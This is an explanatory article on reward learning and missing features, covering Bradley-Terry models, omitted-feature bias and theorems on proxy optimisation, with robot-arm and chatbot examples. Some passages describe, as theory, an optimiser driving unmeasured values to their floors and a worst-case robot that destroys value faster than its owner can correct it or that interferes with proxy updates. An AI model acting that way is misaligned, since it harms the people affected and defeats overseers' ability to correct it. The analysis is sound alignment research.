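# Learning human objectives when the relevant features must be discovered

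## Reward learning and the features it rests on

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour and judgements, without a programmer specifying the objective. It developed in robotics and is now also used to train chatbots. The system usually learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation or piece of text a number that is higher the more people would approve of it. A system can then use this function to search for the behaviour that scores highest.

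Two examples will recur. In the first, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The owner wants the coffee to arrive and the laptop to stay dry, and would also like the arm to keep the cup low and level. In the second, a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, and a rater picks the better of two draft answers, one short and frank, the other long and flattering.

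To score anything, the system first has to describe it. A feature is a measurable property of a situation or text that a reward can depend on, written φ(x). For the arm, closeness to the laptop is a feature, and so are the height of the cup above the table and its tilt. For the chatbot answers, one might use honesty, length and warmth of tone. The feature space is the whole set of features available to the reward. The weights, written w, are numbers saying how much each feature counts, and the simplest reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

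r(x) = w·φ(x)

The reward R for a whole movement, which roboticists call a trajectory, is the sum of r over its states. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes the traditional approach, in which engineers give the robot φ in advance and the robot has to learn w. No choice of weights can express a preference about something the feature space leaves out.

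Suppose the owner's weights are −3 for closeness to the laptop, −1 for height and −2 for tilt, so that all three count against a path. Three possible paths then score as follows.

| Path | Closeness | Height | Tilt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop, cup level | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| Around the laptop, cup level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Around the laptop, cup tilted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −2.2 |

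### Two models of feedback

The owner never states those weights. The robot sees only choices, and it needs a model of how choices come out of a reward.

For a preference comparison, in which a person sees two options and picks one, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the person prefers a to b as

p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

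The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The scores of the two level paths in the table differ by 2.6, so under the model the owner picks the path around the laptop about 93% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

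The same model dominates preference learning for language models today. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that it fixes scores only up to a constant, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The paper also explains what happens when real choices do not follow the model. A rater might prefer a frank answer to a flattering one, the flattering one to a funny one, and the funny one to the frank one, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Fitting then produces the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities come closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a smaller misfit, raters' occasional mistakes when one option is plainly better, by assuming a 10% chance that any given choice was random.

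Demonstrations need a different set-up, because the person performs the task and nobody lays out the alternatives. Inferring a reward from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a reward to behaviour). Its usual model of the demonstrator is the Boltzmann model, in which a person produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to

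exp(βR(τ)).

The parameter β measures how reliably the person acts on the reward. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best path approaches 1. If the three paths in the table were the only ones possible and β were 1, the owner would demonstrate the level path around the laptop about 76% of the time, the tilted one 19% and the path over the laptop 6%. In reality the alternatives include every movement the arm could make, which is too many to list, so practical algorithms work from samples.

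*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the exponential form to the field in order to model the routes that drivers take. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature values as the demonstrations. The argument for the exponential one is that it has the highest entropy among them, so it assumes the least beyond those averages. To learn the weights, the algorithm compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals in the trajectories that its current weights favour, and adjusts the weights to close the difference. If the owner's paths have an average closeness of 0.1 and the robot's have 0.4, the algorithm lowers the weight on closeness.

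The Bradley-Terry model of comparisons and the Boltzmann model of demonstrations are the same model applied to different sets of options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a roughly rational choice from such a set. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. With two options, the Boltzmann probability of choosing a over b is σ(β(R(a) − R(b))), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference scaled by β. The paper applies the same rule to pushing the robot's arm and to switching the robot off. All these kinds of feedback give evidence about the same reward weights w, so a robot can combine them with Bayes' rule by multiplying its prior over w by the likelihood of each piece of feedback.

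### Why known features make learning cheap

Suppose the owner never makes a mistake. Each comparison then rules out every weighting that would have favoured the rejected path. Jeon and colleagues point out that, with a linear reward, each comparison makes a flat cut that divides the space of possible weights in half. Three comparisons, each between paths that differ in a single feature, settle the signs of all three weights and leave one eighth of the space. Later questions trade one feature against another, such as whether a little more tilt is worth a little more distance from the laptop. If the robot starts with a thousand candidate weightings, no two of them proportional, and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, ten answers are enough to identify the right one.

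The two level paths in the table differ in both height and closeness, so the owner's choice between them doesn't show which of the two mattered. Both have a tilt of 0.1, so the choice carries no information about tilt. Tilt is therefore underspecified, meaning that it is in the feature space but the feedback does not determine its weight. To make questions more informative, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the system construct each one to remove as much of the remaining space of weightings as possible. They proved a bound on the number of rounds this takes, and in a simulated driving task their method converged faster than methods that did not choose their questions. When people can make mistakes, each answer shifts probability between weightings without eliminating any. Even so, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning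 from Richer Human Guidance*, tested budgets of no more than 40 questions with seven driving features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane.

The general result behind these numbers comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They consider a reward that is linear in d known features and a learner with n comparisons. Apart from a term for the desired confidence, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so going from three features to 27 takes about nine times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. This guarantee covers error only along directions in which the compared options differed. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases where a system that simply maximises the learned reward falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however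 many comparisons it has, because it can choose an option that the data hardly covered. Lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered options fixes this problem.

Without features, the reward must be learned from the raw state. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a real robot arm and its surroundings by 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, plus the orientation of the hand. Even a linear reward that used only the position numbers would have 27 weights. Ten comparisons constrain at most ten directions in the space of weights, so at least 17 independent directions remain in which the weights can change without altering any prediction about the ten pairs. With three features, three well-chosen comparisons are enough to constrain every direction.

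A linear reward on raw positions would not be enough, since closeness to a laptop is not a weighted sum of coordinates. The comparison method in Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' experiments was a neural network with two layers of 128 units, or roughly 20,000 adjustable parameters. From one demonstration in which the arm curves around the laptop with the cup upright, such a network could learn to reward staying away from the laptop, keeping the cup upright, or moving in curves. All three rewards fit the demonstration, but they favor different motions once somebody moves the laptop.

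### A short history

Ng and Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified its key difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward was a linear combination of known features. They proved that the learner would end up performing nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovered that reward. The proof requires the features to be known, and through the 2000s and well into the 2010s, engineers wrote them by hand.

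Some researchers tried to build features from the demonstrations. As Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues recount, a 2007 method built regression trees to distinguish expert from non-expert trajectories, and a 2010 method combined simple integer features into logical conjunctions. Both still needed an engineer to supply the base components. A 2012 method avoided this requirement by compressing the raw state to the few dimensions along which the demonstrations varied most, but those dimensions are not guaranteed to be the ones the person cares about.

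*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the linear reward with a neural network and used convolutional layers to learn spatial features, so features no longer had to be hand-crafted as long as the state formed a regular grid. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to learn a reward from contractors' choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long, with no hand-made features for the Atari games. The simulated robot tasks used 700 comparisons from people, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which there was no obvious formula. A learner can therefore do without named features when it has a simulator to practise in and hundreds of answers to learn from, but a household robot has neither. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) kept the hand-coded driving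 features, added one that a network learned from comparisons, and found that the combination predicted people's choices better.

Chatbot training uses the deep version, which still contains the old formula. A program can count the words in an answer, but it has no formula for honesty. Zhu and colleagues explain that in a language model φ is usually the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, and w is a new last layer that turns the network's output into a score. φ then outputs a long vector of unnamed numbers. In practice, training on human feedback often adjusts φ as well as w. The reward model, the learned function that scores the chatbot's answers, therefore still depends on features, but ones that no person chose.

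More recent work tries to recover features that people can name. Some researchers have people teach features one at a time through feature traces, which are sequences of states along which one feature steadily decreases. For text, others pass the reward through a layer of named concepts (a concept bottleneck), or use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a network's activations as a short list of active features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still uses the linear reward with the Boltzmann model, but relies on a language model for the features.

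### How a feature space can be wrong

That 2026 work names three faults in a feature set: it may be incomplete, track irrelevant things, or describe the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction. Work on how people and robots represent a task adds a fourth, a difference in meaning.

A feature space is incomplete when it lacks a property people care about, and that property is called a missing feature. An arm that measures height and tilt but has no feature for the laptop cannot represent its owner's main concern. Similarly, a chatbot reward with features for length and warmth but not honesty cannot represent how much people value honesty.

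A feature set can also have the opposite fault, clutter, which means it includes features people don't care about. For example, the arm may track its distance from a bowl on the desk even though the owner does not care about the bowl. The weight on that feature should in principle be zero, but with little data it may not be. If the bowl stood next to the laptop, every demonstration that kept the arm away from the laptop may also have kept it away from the bowl. The feature is then spurious, meaning that it correlates with approval in the training data but is not what people approve of. For text, length is a spurious feature if the better answers in a data set also happen to be longer. Experts run into this problem too. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the raw state, so they reported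 results for training on one or the other.

An error in a feature's level of generality is harder to notice. Suppose the owner says "don't spill coffee on my laptop", and the robot learns a feature for distance to the laptop. The owner probably means electronics in general. On a desk where the laptop is the only device, distance to the laptop and distance to the nearest electronic device are identical, so no feedback from that desk can separate them. They can differ once somebody puts a phone on the desk. A feature can also be too broad, as when the robot learns to avoid every object and will not go near the coaster.

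The last fault is that a feature can measure the wrong quantity. In *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) write φ_H for the person's features and φ_R for the robot's. The person bases feedback on φ_H, but the robot interprets it as if it were based on φ_R. Suppose both have a feature called "distance from the laptop". The owner means horizontal distance, because spilled coffee falls. If the robot computes straight-line distance, it can carry the cup a metre above the keyboard and classify the path as safe. Similarly, a rater who rewards honesty in text may want answers that do not mislead, while the feature measures only whether each sentence is true.

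Learned features can also match the person's meaning only in the settings where the training data was collected. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes features the robot lacks from features it learned badly, which fail in a new room, because the remedies differ. The robot has to ask the person for new data to learn a missing feature, but it can augment the data it already has to improve a badly learned one.

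Bobu, Peng and colleagues put much of this into one measure. They look for the linear map F that best turns the robot's features into the person's, and score the robot's feature space as

−min over F of Σ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

where the sum runs over situations. The first term is large and negative when the robot's features cannot reproduce the person's, whether because one is missing or because it means something else. The second charges a price λ for every dimension, which counts against clutter. Nobody can compute the score for a real person, whose φ_H is not open to inspection, but researchers can do so in experiments where they set the true features themselves. In one such comparison, features that people had taught one at a time had about a third of the error of the raw observations. When the taught features were noisy, the advantage disappeared.

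Ordinary feedback helps with some of these faults more than others. More varied comparisons can push the weight of an irrelevant feature towards zero, and an example with a phone on the desk can reveal that a feature is too narrow. But if the laptop is missing from the feature space, more comparisons will only produce a more confident estimate of the wrong weights.

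## What a missing feature does to the learned objective

A person's feedback reflects everything the person cares about, including features that the learner lacks. The learner can fit that feedback only with the features it has, so the influence of a missing feature ends up in the weights of the others. Optimising the resulting reward can turn a modest error into a large one.

### The omitted-feature calculation

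Suppose the owner of the robot arm has the true reward

r = φ1 + 2φ2

where φ1 is the speed of a delivery and φ2 is the cup's distance from the laptop, with zero as the average of each. The owner rates many deliveries, and each rating is the true reward plus some random noise. The robot has no feature for the laptop. It fits wφ1 to the ratings by least squares, which means that it picks the w with the smallest total squared error.

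If φ2 averages δφ1 among deliveries of a given speed, the ratings at that speed average φ1 + 2δφ1. The fitted weight is therefore

w = 1 + 2δ.

The 1 is the true weight on speed, and the 2δ is the value of distance from the laptop, wrongly credited to speed. On a desk where the fast route leads away from the laptop, φ2 might average 0.5φ1, so the fitted weight is 2, twice the true value. On a desk where the fast route cuts across the laptop, φ2 might average −0.8φ1, which gives a weight of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The learned objective then penalizes fast deliveries, even though the owner likes them.

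More ratings only make the robot more certain of 2 or −0.6. The bias disappears if the owner doesn't care about the missing feature, or if that feature is uncorrelated with the ones the robot has.

The weight of 2 correctly predicts ratings at the first desk, where they rise by 2 on average with each unit of speed, so testing the robot on more ratings from that desk will not expose the error. The error matters when the correlation between speed and distance changes. If the owner moves the robot to the second desk, each extra unit of speed reduces the distance from the laptop by 0.8 units. The true reward then falls by 0.6 while the robot's estimate rises by 2, so the robot carries the coffee quickly over the keyboard. A robot that had learned both weights could have moved between the desks without new feedback.

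Preference comparisons add another distortion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a missing feature shrinks the weights on the other features even when it is uncorrelated with them, whereas with ratings an uncorrelated feature only adds noise. Suppose one path is faster than another by one unit, and is equally likely to be one unit farther from the laptop or one unit closer. The owner picks the faster path with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95 when it is farther from the laptop and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 when it is closer, or 0.61 on average. A learner that has only φ1 will fit a weight of 0.45 to these choices, less than half the true value, and the owner will seem more erratic than they are.

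*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in a related case, where the learner has the right features but computes them from an inaccurate estimate of a partly hidden situation. One term of the bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. A second term grows with the error in the estimate and does not depend on N, so extra comparisons cannot bring the bound below that second term.

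### Why optimisation makes it worse

Optimising the learned reward can change the correlation even if nobody moves the robot. Feedback covers only the behaviour that people saw, and a system that searches for the highest score will go beyond that behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has a low test error but produces poor behaviour once a system optimises it. One cause it describes is a feature that affects the true reward but that the learner does not observe.

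Economists studied a version of this problem long before reward learning. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract, which can never cover every circumstance. It draws on a 1991 analysis by Holmstrom and Milgrom of workers whose jobs combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are not. Both kinds of task draw on the same limited hours, so paying teachers for test scores can move their effort away from creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore work better.

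*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this idea into a general model. The world has L features, called attributes in the paper. A person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each feature. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each feature. Each feature has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L features and is strictly increasing in each of those. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the possible states, and eventually brings the proxy as close as it can to its highest attainable value. The model makes no other assumptions about the robot's path.

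If the state of the world settles under these assumptions, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If one stayed above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimising.

That result alone does not make the outcome bad, since the omitted features might matter little. The main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Consider the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. The condition is that this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u. A move far enough in any direction then leads either to a state that resources do not allow or to one with utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every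 continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L features, and every omitted feature k, optimisation ends with utility at or below u provided that the floor of k is low enough.

The proof extends the argument about freed resources. Among the possible states with utility of at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. If the floor of feature k is low enough, the robot can lower k slightly from that state and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. The new state scores higher than any state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. A robot that pushes the proxy towards its maximum eventually passes the highest score available with utility of at least u, and from then on every state it reaches has utility below u. Conversely, if this set of states is not compact for some u, one can construct an incomplete proxy and a route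 for the robot along which utility keeps returning to at least u.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i). If U and C are sums of separate terms for each feature, and each feature's marginal cost stays above some positive number, then the set is compact when each sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as its feature grows.

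*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a small example. Utility is the sum of two features, x and y, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when both features are 3.32. Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, and the robot's proxy is x alone. If the floor of y is 0, the robot ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. If the floor is −10, utility ends at −5.7, and if the floor is −100, it ends at −95.7. In each case, the robot gains at most 1.32 units of x while lowering y to its floor.

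Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, utility first rises and then falls below where it started as the robot optimises the proxy. The best attainable utility is 20, and fully optimising the proxy leaves 14.1. The loss stops there because the squares of negative numbers also use up resources, so the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. Losses can be unlimited only if the omitted features can keep getting worse while still freeing up resources.

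### Two remedies

One remedy is to keep the robot from affecting the omitted features. If they stay at their starting values, and the proxy equals U with those values filled in, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In Neth's example, a robot that holds y at 3 can raise x to 3.58, which brings utility to 6.58, close to the maximum. But the robot must hold constant many features that nobody has specified, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably.

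The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing against the worst possible robot, which could gain a little x by destroying a huge amount of y before the person has time to react. The best policy against such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only when doing so helps raise the proxy. They also assume that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. If the proxy then contains the J features with the highest sensitivities, every small improvement in the proxy also improves utility.

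At x = 4 and y = 1, for instance, one more unit of x would use 16 units of resources and one more unit of y only 2, so the person should put y in the proxy. As y rises, its sensitivity falls, and the person has to change the proxy before the ranking changes. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. It also requires the robot to move slowly compared with the person's reactions and not to interfere with the updates. Combining the two remedies, by using a proxy made of the most and least sensitive features and holding everything else constant, leads to the best state.

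Neth objects that the second remedy assumes the original problem is already solved. To know which features belong in the proxy, the person has to measure the sensitivity of every feature, and anybody who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest remedy, which is to stop optimising when things get worse. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when the harm is delayed or has other causes. For reward learning, the second remedy requires a feature space that can grow, because a person cannot put the laptop into the proxy if the robot has no feature for it.

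### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also questions how much the theorem covers. It applies to proxies that omit some features entirely, which Neth calls subset proxies. A proxy can also include every feature but combine them too simply, for example by using x + y when the true utility is αx + βy with unknown weights. The theorem does not cover these proxies. A third kind of proxy measures something that people do not value but that correlates with what they do value. The argument that omitted features fall to their minimum values still applies to this third kind, because it does not assume that people value what the proxy measures.

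Even for subset proxies, Neth finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in some cases where optimisation helps. If the example starts at x = y = 2 with the floor of y at 0, the robot raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Replacing x + y with σ(x + y), which always lies between 0 and 1, violates the condition, but the robot behaves exactly as before and still ends in a worse state than (3, 3).

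Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that its fall to the floor would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other features. Since optimisation drives omitted features to their floors, it must then end in a worse state than it started from. The state (3, 3) satisfies this condition and (2, 2) does not. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can check it case by case. If the missing feature is the laptop's safety, the condition holds, because no gain in speed would make up for losing that safety entirely. If the missing feature is distance from a bowl that the owner does not care about, the condition fails and leaving the feature out does no harm. Neither Neth's result nor the original theorem shows how soon the decline begins.

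*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines the case that Neth pointed out. It models human value as f(x) = U(φ(x)), where φ(x) lists the features of a world state x and U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. A tradeoff proxy is a function g(x) = V(φ(x)), where V is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. The proxy therefore omits no features and can differ from f only in how it trades them off against one another.

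Their definition of catastrophe is demanding. Let η be a value below the highest that f can approach and no lower than the lowest. A proxy is η-catastrophic if the expected value of f ends up at or below η as optimisation becomes more powerful, whatever the starting distribution over world states and whatever method of optimisation the system uses. The result also needs the Pareto frontier, the set of feature combinations that no other attainable combination matches in every feature and beats in at least one. (Attainable here includes limits of attainable combinations.) The theorem is then:

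*If the set of attainable feature combinations is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point s\* on the Pareto frontier has U(s\*) ≤ η.*

The maximum of a strictly increasing V must lie on the frontier, because any other point has a neighbour with more of something and no less of anything else. Conversely, for any point on the frontier, the paper constructs a strictly increasing V whose only maximum is that point. The most damage a tradeoff proxy can do is therefore the damage at the worst point on the frontier.

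In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. The frontier runs from a few excellent meals to a great many terrible ones. A proxy can give weight to both features and still score highest at the end with the most meals, where satisfaction is completely sacrificed.

In Neth's example, a very rough weight on the right feature is much better than leaving the feature out. Suppose the proxy is x + ky, where k = 1 would be correct. With k = 0.25, the robot ends at x = 4 and y = 2, which has the same utility as the starting point (3, 3), namely 6. A person can therefore undervalue y by a factor of three and still end with higher utility than at the start. To push y down to a floor of 0, the proxy has to undervalue it by a factor of 19, and for a floor of −10, by a factor of about 20,000. A proxy without y reaches the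 floor in every case.

This tolerance arises because each further unit of x takes more resources than the last. When features trade off at a constant rate, smaller errors matter more. Cross and colleagues give the example of a true value of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. If a and b are non-negative and can add up to at most 10, maximizing the proxy gives b = 10 and a true value of 10, half the maximum.

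Complete catastrophe, in which optimisation leads to the worst possible state, can happen only in an unusual world. The worst state would have to lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no attainable state is better or worse than it in every feature. Cross and colleagues use a rhombus-shaped region to show that such worlds exist, but concede that the shape is "not terribly natural". A restaurant can always serve fewer meals and also serve them badly, so its worst state is not on the frontier. A world where no tradeoff proxy does any harm is equally artificial, since it needs features that do not compete.

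The theorem also proves only that a harmful proxy exists. How likely training is to produce one depends on which proxies training favours, and the model includes no assumption about that. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same research, considers assuming that training favours simple functions, but the choice of language for measuring simplicity can then make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

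If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, the state that maximises it is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy's value can be at most ε too high for the chosen state and at most ε too low for the best. Accuracy on nearly all states is not enough. For a continuous world with values from 0 to 1, Cross and colleagues proved that a completely catastrophic proxy can pass any test that only limits how often the proxy is off by more than some tolerance, however strict the test. Their construction adds a thin spike of high value at the worst state, and they do not expect training to produce anything so contrived. A missing feature is a more ordinary reason for a proxy to be accurate on the training data and badly wrong elsewhere. The weight of 2 on speed predicts the ratings well on the first desk but is wrong for every desk where the fast route crosses the laptop.

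### When the person's representation differs from the learner's

So far, the person has had every relevant feature and the learner has lacked some. Bobu and colleagues' notation of φ_H and φ_R also covers the reverse case, where the person lacks features that the robot has. Neither observes the full state of the world. The person receives observations o_H through the senses, the robot receives o_R through its sensors, and each reduces them to a representation, φ_H(o_H) or φ_R(o_R). When the robot is missing a feature, no function of φ_R(o_R) can reproduce φ_H(o_H), because some situations that differ in the person's representation are identical in the robot's.

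A robot can also learn the wrong objective when its representation is richer than the person's. People overlook much of what is in front of them and act on what they notice. If the robot assumes the person saw everything it sees, it will treat an oversight as a preference.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, worked this out for inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through unlocked buildings. Alice doesn't know they are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows the buildings are unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

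Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the observer's mistake in its likelihood. Given a path ζ, it computes

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

where P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with reward R would take the path while planning with the true dynamics T, the rules for which actions lead where. Rane and colleagues replace T with a construal T̃, the simplified version of the task that the person has in mind, and infer it together with the reward:

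P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

The test of this idea used three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles are three-by-three blocks of squares, and some contain light-blue notches that a person can walk through. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker prefers pink but doesn't realise that the notches are passable. The walker goes to the pink goal in the one maze where it can be reached without the notches, and settles for yellow in the other two.

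A simplified calculation shows how inferring both preference and knowledge helps. Suppose walkers choose their preferred goal 90% of the time when they believe both are reachable, and that all combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at first. If the walker knows about the notches, one visit to pink and two to yellow have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for someone who prefers pink and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for someone who prefers yellow. A model that assumes the walker knows therefore gives yellow a 90% probability of being the preferred goal. If the walker doesn't know, the two visits to yellow were forced, and the probabilities are 0.9 for someone who prefers pink and 0.1 for someone who prefers yellow. Combining all four cases gives an 83% chance that the walker prefers pink. For a walker who doesn't know about the notches, only the visit to pink is evidence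 of preference, because it was the only real choice.

The simulations gave the same result. The model that inferred only rewards assigned high probability to the walker preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred pink. When the walker did understand the notches, the two models performed about equally well.

Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the same paths. In the hard scenario, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's average judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the reward-only model's failure in the hard scenario is better evidence than the difference between the correlations.

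The paper also gives a bound on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring construals. With discount factor γ and largest reward |R|max, the loss is at most

γ|R|max/(1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁

where the last factor is the largest difference between the true and the imagined outcome probabilities of any action. The bound is loose for a mistake as large as Alice's. A door that she wrongly believes to be locked makes the last factor 2, so with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1 the bound is 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20. It leaves room for a severe loss without showing that one is likely. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found a similar gap between worst cases and typical ones. In theory, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In experiments with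 several kinds of human bias, the reward error consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour.

Joint inference can also suffer from missing features. Rane and colleagues knew that a walker might overlook notches, and they wrote that possibility into the model by hand. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list would not be enough. If Alice avoids the courtyard because of a barking dog, but the model contains only locked and unlocked doors, it can only attribute her route to what she knows about the doors or how much she likes the bakery.

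## Learning features and weights together from feedback

One way to handle missing features is to learn them from feedback along with the weights. In chatbot reward models, for example, preference comparisons usually train both the pretrained network that computes φ and the new last layer that holds w.

Designers can choose how much φ changes during training. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) lists three options: train only the new layer and freeze the rest, add a small network between the frozen part and the output, or also make limited adjustments to the earlier layers. Training fewer parameters requires fewer comparisons, but it ties the reward more closely to what the pretrained network already represents.

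Ordinary amounts of feedback are far too little to learn a reward from raw text alone. A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces and a limit of 2,048 pieces per text allow about 10^9226 possible texts, and two answers that share almost no words can be equally misleading. A network that starts from scratch would have to learn what words mean before it could learn that raters dislike misleading answers. A network trained to predict text has already learned much of this, because what comes next often depends on whether the previous statement was true, polite or relevant. Training on the comparisons then mostly has to find a direction in φ that matches approval.

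This can take surprisingly little data. Bose and colleagues froze the 4,096 features of an existing reward model and fitted one set of weights to roughly 2,500 comparisons from 643 people. Accuracy in predicting other people's choices rose from 57.3% to 61.0%. That is too few comparisons to determine 4,096 weights, but gradient descent that starts from zero changes the weights only along the differences between the compared answers' features, so the weights stay near zero in directions where those answers hardly varied. The gain is modest, and the frozen network had already learned from other preference data, so pretraining on text accounts for only part of the result.

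### Why comparisons do not settle the features

Suppose a reward model has features φ and weights w. Take any invertible matrix A, and build a second model with features Aφ and weights A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The second model's reward is

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w·φ.

Each text gets the same reward from both models. Any comparison, including one nobody has made yet, therefore has the same probability under both, so no amount of further data can favour one model over the other.

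A chatbot's reward might be helpfulness plus honesty, each with weight 1. A second model could compute the same reward from the sum and difference of these two features, with weights 1 and 0.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Sum | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both models predict that a rater picks the frank answer 62% of the time. An engineer who inspects the weights will find a weight of 1 on honesty in the first model but no honesty feature in the second. In either model, raising honesty by one unit would raise the reward by 1. To measure this effect, the engineer needs pairs of answers that differ only in honesty.

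The choice of features starts to matter when somebody edits the model. Deleting the difference from the second model changes no reward, because its weight is zero, but the model can then no longer represent a person who cares more about honesty than about helpfulness. Training on this one reward doesn't preserve the difference either, since the network could replace a zero-weight feature with a word count and fit the comparisons just as well.

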